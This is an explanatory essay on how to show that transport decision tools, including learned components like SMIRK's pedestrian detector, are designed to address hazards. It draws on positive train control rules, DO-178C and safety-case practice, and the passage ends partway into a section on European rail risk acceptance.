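# Showing that an AI decision tool in transport is designed to address a hazard

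## Hazards, safety functions and learned decision tools

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough or at all. Many versions react to pedestrians as well as to vehicles ahead. It is a decision tool, meaning software that recommends or takes an operational decision, such as to brake a car, turn an aircraft or reroute a train. Makers and operators of such tools often claim that a tool is designed to address a hazard, such as a car failing to brake for someone crossing the road. A hazard claim like this specifies a system, a hazard and the conditions under which the claim holds, and it needs evidence. Engineers know fairly well how to supply that evidence when a programmer wrote the software's rules, but they have much less experience with software that learned its behaviour from data.

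### A car that brakes for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is a convenient example because it presents a pedestrian braking system together with the whole argument for its safety. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its makers warn against using it in a real vehicle. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates how many seconds remain before the car would hit it. If fewer than four seconds remain (about 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h), the software passes the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second trained network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules check for physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes both checks.

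A hazard is a state of a system that, together with particular surrounding conditions, can lead to harm, meaning injury or death. The SMIRK team identified two hazards in a workshop. In the first, the missed pedestrian, the car is heading for someone and SMIRK does not brake. In the second, ghost braking, SMIRK brakes hard when it should not, for example because the detector has mistaken a traffic cone for a person. Neither state is harmful by itself. A missed pedestrian may jump clear, and ghost braking on an empty road may only startle the driver.

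Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The team rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver has a good chance of controlling the situation by braking. It rated ghost braking as slightly less severe but much harder to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Ghost braking also happens in real vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report, there were 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some instances the truck came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

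A safety function is something a system does to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. SMIRK's safety function is to brake for a pedestrian on a collision course, which lowers the speed of the impact even when it is too late to stop. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or component must do to keep a hazard under control. At the top level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement guards against both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. To make it checkable on the detector, the team set numerical limits. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians, counted image by image, and within 80 metres, it may report at most one false pedestrian per thousand images.

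These numbers hold only under SMIRK's operating conditions (usually called the operational design domain in road transport), which are the places, weather, traffic and other circumstances that its makers' claims cover. The conditions are very narrow: a single-lane country road with clear markings, no other traffic, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, and at most one pedestrian, upright, who keeps to a constant speed and direction. The team deliberately chose ideal conditions so that it could finish the argument, but a carmaker would have to cover more. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that requires pedestrian braking on new American cars, NHTSA reports that 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, so a system could meet every one of SMIRK's requirements and prevent none of those deaths.

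Some risk also remains inside the operating conditions after the design measures have been taken, and this is called residual risk. SMIRK's 7 per cent allowance contributes to it, although a single missed image delays detection by only a tenth of a second if the detector finds the pedestrian in the next one. For cars already on the road, the same rule cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, that pedestrian braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent, so roughly three in four still happen. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the designers have to change the system or narrow its operating conditions.

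### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. The SMIRK team kept a set of test images out of development, and engineers from a firm that had not worked on the detector ran the tests. If the detector had missed 9 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, it would have failed verification because the limit is 7 per cent, and the remedy would have been to improve it.

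Something similar has happened on a larger scale with American cars. The 2024 rule requires pedestrian braking to work in darkness as well as daylight, at speeds up to 73 km/h. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. No carmaker has broken the rule, since its main deadline is September 2029, and in November 2026 the agency proposed moving that deadline to September 2031 while keeping the requirement. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* quotes the NHTSA administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

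Validation means checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the real use. For example, a team might allow its detector to miss 30 per cent of pedestrians, then build one that misses 28 per cent of those in the test images. The detector would pass every test against its requirement, and more testing of the same kind would not show that the requirement is too lax.

US regulators encountered a real case of a requirement set too low, though for speed rather than detection rate. In March 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 per cent of the US light-vehicle market committed to making low-speed automatic braking standard on nearly all new models by September 2022. They largely did so, and about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of it. But when NHTSA justified a compulsory standard, it pointed out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur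 in crashes above 40 km/h, which the commitment did not cover.

Validation therefore depends on people comparing the requirements with the world. The SMIRK team did some of this by formal inspection, in which reviewers first read the requirements document alone, each from an assigned point of view, and then met to pool their findings. They found that two requirements were missing, one for detecting pedestrians of any size in the image and one for detecting them whatever their appearance. Without these, a detector that missed pedestrians who appeared small in the image could have met every listed requirement.

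A requirement can also use the wrong measure. SMIRK's detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the testers counted the box as correct only if it overlapped sufficiently with the true outline. Borg and colleagues show a case in which the box was far too small, so the test scored it as a false detection. But the box did contain a pedestrian, and braking would have been right if that person had been in the car's path. A safety requirement has to connect the detector's error rate to the frequency of the hazard, because the two are different quantities.

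### What makes a component learned

A learned component is one whose behaviour was set by training on data rather than written out as rules. SMIRK contains both learned and hand-written components. A programmer wrote the rule that pedestrians do not fly, and anyone who reads the code can find it and disagree with it. The pedestrian detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters, and it has about 7.5 million of them.

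In outline, training starts with parameter values that produce useless output. The training program feeds the network an image for which the correct answer is known, here the position of a simulated pedestrian, and a formula scores how far the network's output is from that answer. The program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. SMIRK's developers ran this procedure ten times over their training images, eight images at a step. The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the developers then set the cut-off at 0.448 to keep false detections within their limit on a separate set of 27,843 images. A lower cut-off would catch more pedestrians but produce more false detections. The developers made some consequential choices directly, such as this cut-off, but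 they did not individually choose the values of the network's 7.5 million parameters.

Reading the code therefore does not reveal the detector's rules. The code describes 191 layers of arithmetic, which the team took unmodified from a public software package. The same code would find traffic cones if it were trained on different images. The difference between a pedestrian detector and a cone detector is in the parameters. An engineer can print all of them, but they are not a list of conditions to check one by one. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty for developers, who in machine learning give the computer experience of a task and do not directly define the objective.

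The pedestrians in SMIRK's development images came from three simulated figures, two men and a woman. The simulator also offers a child, but the team reserved the child for the verification images. In conventional software, a reviewer could look for the part that deals with small pedestrians. SMIRK's detector has no such part, so the developers have to run it on images of children and count how many it detects. Even a good result covers only the child they tested, in the positions they tested. Some methods highlight which regions of an image influenced an output, and these can help an assessor, but SMIRK's networks come with no explanation of their outputs.

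### Tools that advise and tools that act

Some decision tools leave the action to a person. In a car, a forward collision warning sounds an alert or lights a symbol but does not apply the brakes. Automatic emergency braking applies them itself. The American rule requires both in the same vehicle, with the warning meant to prompt the driver to act and the brakes to engage if the driver does too little.

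In aviation, the traffic collision avoidance system on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are converging dangerously. On most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre, but on some Airbus models the autopilot can fly it, so nearly the same calculation can be used either to advise pilots or to control the aircraft. On railways, driver advisory systems recommend a speed that saves energy and keeps the train on time, which the driver may ignore, while the Docklands Light Railway in London runs its trains automatically. McDermid and colleagues cite it as an established autonomous system, and they credit the good record of such railways partly to barriers that keep people off the track and signalling that controls the other trains. A car on a public road has neither protection, so its software has to handle many more situations.

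None of these air and rail examples depends on a learned component. Whether a tool acts or only advises is separate from whether it learned its behaviour, and a hazard claim has to cover both. A tool that advises relies on a person to notice the advice, judge it and respond in time, so that person is part of the safety function. If the tool acts, a false alarm leads to a physical action, as in the Freightliner complaints.

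### Grading rigour, and the safety case

Transport engineers demand more careful work on a function the worse its failure would be. In civil aviation, each function and each piece of software receives a design assurance level from A to E, with A for failures that could bring down the aircraft and E for those with no effect on safety. Rail uses safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest, so the letters run in the opposite direction to aviation's. They derive the level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause it, and how well people could control the outcome. Poor controllability raises the level, so ghost braking may call for stricter treatment than a missed pedestrian, even though the SMIRK team judged the missed pedestrian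 more severe. A higher level requires more thorough tests, more documentation and more checking by people independent of the developers. For software, the level indicates how rigorous this work must be, not how often the finished tool fails. Borg and colleagues also note that the conventional standards do not fully fit systems with learned components.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Its author divides a broad claim, such as that the pedestrian detector is safe enough for its role in SMIRK, into narrower ones: the requirements are right, the training images cover the operating conditions, the detector meets its performance targets, and the complete system still works with the detector installed. Each narrower claim is supported by evidence an outsider can inspect, such as a test report or a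 record of how the developers generated the data. Safety engineers disagree about how much a safety case adds to compliance with a standard, but its author must show why each piece of evidence is relevant. This is laborious, since the method the SMIRK team followed calls for 34 separate items, and the team needed all of them to cover one pedestrian on an empty road in daylight.

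## What it means to say a system is designed to address a hazard

The claim at the top of a safety case needs exact wording, and "designed to" is inexact. In ordinary English, a leaky umbrella is still designed to keep off the rain. A hazard claim is stricter, and it is false if the system was only intended to address the hazard.

American railways use positive train control, equipment that automatically slows or stops a train when the crew fails to. It is a good example here because Congress wrote into law what it is designed to prevent, and because it has no learned component to complicate the question. In September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. A month later Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. The United States Code's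 *Implementation of positive train control systems* defines it as a system "designed to prevent" collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering track work zones without permission, and trains running through a switch (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) left in the wrong position.

### The five parts of the claim

A hazard claim is easier to check in five parts. The division is an analytical tool and has no legal or official standing.

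1. Someone has identified the hazard.
2. There is a causal account of how the hazard arises and leads to harm.
3. The designers chose a feature to break that account, so that one step no longer leads to the next.
4. The built system has the feature, and the feature works under the stated operating conditions.
5. The feature adds no unacceptable new hazard.

The claim fails if any part fails. Aviation engineers divide it more coarsely, into intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means roughly that nothing extra in the system does unacceptable harm.

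Identifying the hazard requires separating it from the accident it can lead to. Collisions and derailments are accidents, in which the harm is already under way. Entering a work zone or running through a wrongly set switch is a hazard in the strict sense, because a train can do either without hurting anyone. The difference mattered in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), which turned the law into detailed rules. Rail unions objected that a duty to prevent "overspeed derailments" seemed unenforceable until a train derailed, and most speeding trains do not. The agency kept the wording but replied that a system must enforce speed limits whether or not a derailment follows. In effect, it treated the hazard as a train exceeding its limit. It allowed some leeway because it knew of systems that warn the driver at 3 mph over the limit and brake at 5 mph over,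 but it required railroads to justify such margins.

The causal account behind positive train control starts with a mistake by the crew. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's fact sheet *Positive train control system*, the equipment is meant for cases in which distraction, fatigue or reduced awareness leads a crew to disobey a signal or speed limit. The train then passes the point where it should have stopped or slowed, and people may be hurt if another train, a sharp turn or a track gang lies ahead. On one Chicago commuter line, drivers twice took trains at more than 60 mph through crossovers (short tracks that link parallel lines) designed for 10 mph. A causal account also helps to identify what a feature cannot do. Broken rails are the leading cause of derailments, but they involve no mistake by the crew, so braking for missed signals does not prevent the derailments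 they cause. The regulator deals with broken rails separately, by capping speeds on track that has no way to detect them.

The designers of positive train control chose to interrupt the sequence of events between the crew's mistake and the train's arrival at the point of danger. An onboard computer continuously calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed and weight and the gradient and curvature of the track. The computer first warns the driver. If the driver does not respond in time, for example because they are asleep, it applies the brakes, and the driver cannot release them until the train has stopped.

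A feature that addresses one hazard can create another, as with SMIRK's ghost braking. This happened on railways at diamond crossings, where two lines cross on the level. If only one line has positive train control, no onboard system will stop a train on the other. Where trains on either line may exceed 40 mph, one remedy in the rule is a 20 mph limit on the approach combined with a split-point derail, which deliberately sends a train off the rails before it reaches the crossing. CSX, a freight railroad, objected that a derailed train might cause a secondary collision. The Federal Railroad Administration agreed that full train control on both lines would be better, but held that derails were necessary where that was missing and that the low speed would limit the damage. The fifth part excludes only unacceptable new hazards because many useful features add some hazard, and somebody has to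 judge whether the benefit justifies it.

### "Designed to prevent" and "reliably and functionally prevent"

Congress left the details to the regulator, which had to specify the "essential functionalities" of train control and certify each system before a railroad could put it into normal service. The resulting rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, uses different wording and requires a system to "reliably and functionally prevent" the four events. The statute's phrase describes the designers' aim and, read alone, might require only a good plan. The rule brings in the fourth part of a hazard claim because its wording concerns the equipment as installed.

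In its *Information Guide on Positive Train Control in 49 CFR Part 236* (2022), the Federal Railroad Administration explains that the rule sets out how a railroad must configure a system for it to count as reliably and functionally preventing the four events. This is less demanding than the literal wording, under which a single collision would show that a system had not prevented collisions. The system must enforce speed limits, including temporary ones, and stop a train at the boundary of a work zone unless the train has permission to enter. For switches and other trains, it must stop the train in some circumstances and hold it to "restricted speed" in others. The guide has no legal force of its own, but the rule contains the same idea. Where trains have to run at restricted speed, a system counts as configured to prevent collisions if it enforces the upper limit of that speed.

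Restricted speed means a speed at which the driver could stop within half the distance he or she can see, and never more than 20 mph (32 km/h). The equipment enforces only the ceiling, which some railroads set at 15 mph, and the driver must judge the visible distance. On a foggy curve where 8 mph would be right, the system could let a train run into the back of another at 19 mph. The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledges that rear-end collisions have happened at or below restricted speed in poor visibility. In 2010 it argued that such collisions would become rarer and less severe because of the ceiling and the cab display, which continually reminds the driver of the restriction. It also said openly that it accepted the risk remaining under the rule.

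Other collisions are outside the claim for different reasons. The rule does not require the equipment to prevent a collision in which a train derails onto a neighbouring track and hits another train there. Most systems rely on the signals to detect trains, usually through an electrical circuit in the rails. If that detection fails, the train behind may get a clear signal and run into the one ahead, even though its positive train control is working as built. The equipment protects only the work zone that the dispatcher has entered. The regulator reports several near misses in which track workers were outside their zone or had not set one up properly, and a case in which a worker requested a zone on the wrong track.

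Collisions with cars at level crossings were not among the four events, but the Federal Railroad Administration required train control systems to provide a warning or enforcement when a dispatcher orders trains to stop or slow down at a crossing with faulty warning equipment. The Association of American Railroads objected that this was unrelated to the functions Congress had mandated. The agency replied that Congress had told it to write rules for train control that included the four core functions, and that failures to follow such orders had often led to catastrophe.

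The technical use of "prevent" arguably misleads the public. A passenger hurt in a 15 mph rear-end collision would be surprised to learn that the train had a system that "reliably prevents collisions." But the technology available in 2010 did not always track the rear of each train, so railroads could not have installed a system that met a literal reading of the phrase. A railroad can still defend the hazard claim if it states the exceptions alongside it. For example, it could claim that its equipment is designed to prevent collisions above restricted speed that result from a crew's failure to obey a signal, on track where the signals detect trains correctly.

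### What the safety plan must show

Before a railroad can put positive train control into service, it must submit a safety plan to the regulator and obtain certification. The plan resembles a safety case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must include a log of safety-relevant hazards with a maximum threshold for each. A single occurrence of a previously unidentified hazard exceeds the threshold. The railroad must describe how it mitigates each hazard, assess the risk of the system as built, and report how it verified and validated the system. It must also document every way the system or its operating conditions differ from the approved development plan, and describe the tests that will check that the protection has not deteriorated over years of use and repair.

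The amount of proof depends on the type of system. Most are overlays, which work on top of the existing signals. If the designers of an overlay did not follow the safety assurance principles in the rule, the railroad must show that the system reduces the risk of the relevant accidents by at least 80 per cent. For example, if the railroad could expect ten such accidents of equal severity on a line over 30 years without the system, it would have to show that it could expect no more than two with it. The calculation must include every operational change the railroad plans to introduce at the same time. If it also plans to run faster trains, for instance, it must subtract the extra risk from the reduction.

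An overlay that follows the principles needs documents to prove it, but its risk assessment can be shorter. For a stand-alone system, which replaces the signals or runs where there were none, the railroad must instead establish with a high degree of confidence that the system introduces no new hazards without mitigating them. This makes the fifth part of the hazard claim more important, presumably because a stand-alone system has no older signals to protect against its errors.

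### Four claims that resemble a hazard claim

People often support a hazard claim with evidence for a different claim. The easiest one to make is that the system is intended for safety. Before the 2008 law, the regulator, Amtrak, the freight railroads' association, the state of Illinois and Union Pacific set up a joint train control programme, and installed and tested a system on parts of a line in Illinois. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the system did not prove viable as then conceived. It was intended for safety, but a hazard claim would have failed because the system as built did not do the job. A system that is designed to address a hazard is always intended for safety, because anyone who chooses a feature in order to break a path to harm has a safety purpose.

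A conformity claim, that a system meets the requirements of a standard or rule, can also be true when a hazard claim is false, or the reverse. A system that enforces the 20 mph ceiling can conform to the federal rule without preventing every collision between trains. A train breaks the rule if its lead locomotive lacks the required event recorder, which stores data for investigators, even though its automatic brakes would work just as well without it.

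Being designed to address a hazard is also different from having a good safety record. The Federal Railroad Administration noted in 2010 that collisions at diamond crossings were infrequent, because one line usually has priority and crews expect to wait for a signal. A crossing could therefore have a clean record without any equipment to stop a train whose driver missed the signal. Conversely, on a newly equipped line where no driver has yet made a mistake, the equipment has prevented nothing, but all five parts of the hazard claim may hold. Railroads report each quarter how many accidents their systems have prevented, but these counts need interpretation. When the brakes stop a train short of a red signal, nobody can be certain that it would have hit anything.

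The claim that a railway is acceptably safe overall covers all its hazards together. A line could have excellent train control but rails too worn to run trains on. Conversely, the regulator can judge the risk on some freight lines low enough to excuse them from installing positive train control, even though no onboard equipment will then brake for a missed signal. To be excused under the Code of Federal Regulations, a line must carry less than 15 million gross tons a year and fewer than 100 carloads of materials that are poisonous to inhale, among other conditions.

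### Degrees of addressing a hazard

Addressing a hazard can mean anything from removing it to putting up a notice about it. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks the options in an order of precedence. *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a page on the defence procurement site AcqNotes, explains that the order runs from the most effective option to the least. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The table applies the order to the hazard of a train entering a track where people are working.

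| Option | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Choose a design in which the hazard cannot arise | Inspect the track from a train, so that nobody has to stand on it |
| Reduce | Alter the design to make harm less likely or less severe | Use track parts that need repair less often |
| Add engineered protection | Install equipment that interrupts the hazard | Brake automatically at the edge of the work zone |
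| Warn | Alert a person, who then has to act | Show the driver that there is a work zone ahead |
| Rely on procedures | Give people rules and training | Make the crew call the worker in charge before they arrive |

The first two examples are hypothetical, but American railways use the other three. Positive train control is engineered protection. On freight lines that the regulator exempts from it, crews must follow a procedure instead. They must notify the worker in charge at least two miles before they reach the work zone, or as soon as practical if they did not know about it in advance.

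The grade of a measure can be lower than it appears. The Federal Railroad Administration described earlier systems in which the driver could acknowledge a work-zone warning by pressing a key, even in error, and then proceed into the zone. The trains had automatic brakes, but the workers' safety depended on the driver's response, so the system was only a warning. Rail unions asked the agency to refuse approval to such designs. The agency shared their concern and strongly encouraged railroads to use a portable terminal with which the worker in charge admits each train. However, it did not require the terminal, and left each railroad to propose a method in its safety plan.

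Warnings are weak protection against the worst hazards. An older version of the military guidance, reproduced in AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, required designers to get a specific waiver before relying on warnings or written advice alone for hazards in the two most serious categories. But the order of precedence ranks types of measure, not how well a particular measure performs, and a strictly followed procedure may protect people better than an unreliable brake. A hazard claim should therefore state both the type of measure and its expected effect.

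### Three hard cases

Sometimes a feature reduces a hazard that nobody had in mind. The track at a diamond crossing wears heavily, so railroads tend to limit trains there to 40 mph. The lower speed also makes any collision less violent. If wear was the only reason for the limit, a hazard claim about collisions fails at the third part, because nobody chose the limit to make them less harmful. The purpose of the limit matters even though passengers benefit either way. If an engineer later developed a harder-wearing crossing, the railroad would have a good reason to raise the limit, and its records would not show that doing so increases another risk.

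A second difficult case is an automatic brake that is meant to act when a driver misses a signal but works one time in ten. Its designers identified the hazard, had a sound causal account and chose a suitable feature, so the claim depends on the fourth part. "Designed to prevent" is false on any useful reading, and the brake would fall far short of the regulator's 80 per cent test. "Designed to reduce the risk by about a tenth" could be true, although drivers who trusted the brake might become less careful and cancel out that small gain. The reason the brake fails also matters. If the failures are random, nobody can say in advance which trains it will protect. If it always works in dry weather and never in wet weather, a claim limited to dry weather could be true, however rarely the weather is dry. The definition of a hazard claim cannot set a minimum success rate, so the people who make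 the claim have to state one and defend it, as the SMIRK team did when it limited missed pedestrians to 7 per cent.

A company may also write down a system's purpose only after building it. If its engineers had the hazard in mind all along and neglected the paperwork, the claim may be true, but the evidence for the third part is weak. An assessor would have to look for evidence from the development period, such as meeting notes, rejected alternatives or tests that make sense only if the engineers were thinking about that hazard. If nobody thought of the hazard until the company needed a selling point, the company did not originally design the system to address it, however well the system performs.

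Even so, a company can justify the claim later if it does the missing work. The 40 mph limit at diamond crossings is an example. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration gave three reasons for requiring derails or automatic stops on unequipped lines only where a speed limit at the crossing exceeds 40 mph: collisions there were infrequent, railroads already tended to keep to that speed because of wear, and faster trains do more damage. A limit that originated in track maintenance thus gained a documented role in controlling collision risk. A railroad that now raises the limit above 40 mph at a crossing with an unequipped line must provide the stronger protection. The claim is justified for the arrangement adopted in 2010, whatever the limit was first meant to do, because the regulator analysed the hazard, gave reasons for relying on the limit and attached consequences to changing it.

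## Meeting a standard and arguing from the hazard

A maker can argue in two ways that its system controls a hazard. It can show that the system meets an accepted standard and infer control from that, or it can start from the hazard and argue step by step that the design controls it. Makers of aircraft software have mostly relied on standards, and the inference is often sound. But the inference depends on premises that engineers seldom write down, and some of these become doubtful when the software learned its behaviour from data.

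### From conformity to safety

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, issued it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. As Holloway notes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, complying with the previous edition was the primary way to get regulatory approval for about two decades. The standard consists mainly of objectives, such as having accurate and consistent requirements. More objectives apply when a possible failure is more severe, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

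To get from "this software meets the standard" to "this software controls the hazard", a company needs at least three premises:

1. The standard covers this kind of hazard.
2. The standard suits this kind of system.
3. The company has truly shown that it conforms.

There must also be a reason to think that meeting the objectives keeps the hazard under control. DO-178C does not set out such an argument, so two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon, reconstructed one for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Explicate ’78* (2018). They kept as close as they could to the standard's own words and did not guess at reasons that it does not give.

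At level D, the argument they found concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Its two main premises are that the software's requirements faithfully develop what the aircraft's designers require of the software, and that the finished code satisfies those requirements. A separate "confidence argument" contains the objectives about process, such as planning, version control and quality assurance. Every objective that level A adds to level B belongs to this confidence argument.

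The argument draws a conclusion about safety from two main premises about correctness. Holloway and Graydon point out that equating the two is not justified in general. Equating them works for aircraft because DO-178C assumes a separate safety process, in which other engineers identify the hazards and put everything needed to control them into the requirements. If they have done so, correct software is also safe. DO-178C therefore covers hazards only indirectly, and software that correctly implements its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements overlook a hazard.

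An accident at Warsaw in September 1993 illustrates the problem. An Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with a tailwind, and one main landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other. The design allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both main gears, to keep it from operating in flight. The spoilers, wing panels that help press a landing aircraft onto its wheels, had similar protection. The software did what its requirements specified, but the aircraft slowed too late and ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also criticised design features that limited the use of the brakes.

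DO-178C also assumes that someone outside the software team supplies sound requirements and programmers turn them into code. Holloway and Graydon warn that the standard would not be enough on its own in industries where software developers usually write their own requirements. They also wonder whether safety assessment and software development can stay separate even in aviation, as software takes over more functions.

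Whether a company has shown conformity depends on its records. DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities these records should have, but none of its objectives directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suggest that assessors may differ in how much they demand, which could explain why some applicants report doing far more work than others to gain approval.

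The reconstruction also showed that the standard gives few reasons for its objectives. At level D, for example, a company must show that its software requirements comply with the aircraft's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced to their origin. At level C it must also show, among other things, that these requirements are verifiable. DO-178C does not explain why the shorter list is enough at the lower level. The committee that wrote it tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why.

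The missing reasons for a standard's objectives matter little while the technology stays the same, because engineers can point to experience. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, acknowledge that aviation software has a good safety record, but add that little is known about whether standards for such software work. The record could owe as much to cautious companies and experienced staff as to the objectives. The missing reasons become a practical problem when the technology is new, because nobody can tell whether an objective still helps without knowing what it was supposed to achieve.

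### Tracing and code coverage for a trained network

Tracing connects each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. On a train, an engineer could trace a requirement to warn the driver at 3 mph over the limit to the few lines that compare the train's speed with the limit. If the warning came late, the engineer would know to check those lines. In SMIRK, the limits on missed pedestrians and on false detections both trace to the whole detector network. An engineer could record both links correctly without learning why the detector misses a pedestrian.

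Code coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Testers measure coverage to find code that tests based on the requirements never reach. Such code means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

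A detector like SMIRK's does the same arithmetic on every image, so one picture of an empty road would run nearly every statement in its code. The developers could therefore come close to full statement coverage without showing the detector a pedestrian. Decision coverage adds little because the network's code contains few decisions, and neither measure covers the parameters.

DO-178C covers data files that influence how a program behaves, and developers must show that each file is correct and complete. If a file contains temperature limits for an engine, an engineer can compare every number with a specification. A trained network's parameters have no such specification, so the engineer can confirm that the file on the aircraft is identical to the one that training produced, but not that each value is correct.

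Training also weakens the link between software development and the safety process. When programmers add a requirement that does not come directly from the aircraft's requirements, DO-178C requires them to report it to the safety assessors, in case it creates a hazard. Training can add behaviour without anyone writing a requirement for it. Suppose a detector has learned to find people partly by their shadows. The developers would have nothing to report, because they did not choose this behaviour and may not know about it, so the assessors would have no reason to ask whether the detector misses people on overcast days.

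So for a learned component, the weakest premise is that the standard suits the system. The premise that the standard covers the hazard is also weaker, because the safety assessors may never find out about behaviour that arose in training. Conformity becomes too easy to show in some respects, because the developers can meet a coverage objective without learning much about the detector.

The aviation industry accepts much of this criticism. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International) explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), contrast software that people design for other people to inspect with a trained model.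 A machine produces the model's detailed design, which does not trace directly to a functional need.

Avoiding learned components altogether would remove the difficulty, but it would also rule out some functions that conventional engineering cannot readily provide. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of perception in poor visibility. Much of DO-178C remains useful for a learned component. Someone still has to control the versions, confirm that the aircraft carries the tested network, and check that the code does the arithmetic correctly. But these checks do not show that the network's behaviour keeps a hazard under control.

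### Starting from the hazard

Someone writing a safety case starts with the hazard. For SMIRK, they could start with a missed pedestrian, decide how often the system may allow one, and work out what the detector must therefore achieve. They choose the evidence only after that. They can leave out code coverage if it contributes nothing to the argument, and they can include a count of missed children even if no standard requires one.

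The author must also give reasons that others can dispute. For example, the author might argue that the detector can miss a person in some images because it soon gets another image. An assessor could object that the misses may be consecutive, because someone in an unusual pose looks unusual in every image. The author would then need evidence about consecutive misses, not just a better average over separate images. This exchange might never happen with a conformity report, because the assessor there decides whether the company met the objective.

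Holloway and Graydon describe this kind of argument as a way to document what engineers already do rather than a new way of engineering. It cannot supply knowledge that the engineers lack. For instance, a safety case's conclusion that the designers have eliminated all identified hazards still depends on their having identified all the credible ones. The approach also requires an assessor who knows enough to recognise a bad argument.

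Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She argues that designers already try to convince themselves that their system is safe, so safety engineers are most useful when they try to show that it is unsafe.

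Defenders of safety cases can reply that the argument may include the results of such a search. The author can list specific reasons to doubt each claim and answer them, and an independent reviewer can look for more. A developer who needs a signature on a DO-178C objective also has a motive to find only favourable evidence. But the objection affects safety cases more, because a standard's objectives are fixed before the project begins and a developer cannot drop an inconvenient one. Someone writing a safety case has more freedom over what to include, so the reviewer's independence matters more.

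The Nimrod disaster showed how badly a safety case can go wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for about 30 years was already safe. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

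Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, so that the people who run the aircraft could understand and use them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. The Nimrod's safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed. The people who wrote it could still have found the danger, but they had little expectation of doing so. The same could happen with a learned tool that has been in service for years, if its maker writes the safety case to satisfy a new rule and treats the lack of accidents as proof of safety.

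### Three ways to accept a risk on European railways

European railways have a legal procedure that combines the two approaches. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 applies when a company makes a significant change to the railway's equipment, operation or organisation. The company must identify the hazards and keep a record of them. For each hazard that it cannot dismiss as broadly acceptable, it must use one or more of three methods to show that the risk is acceptable. An independent body assesses the work.

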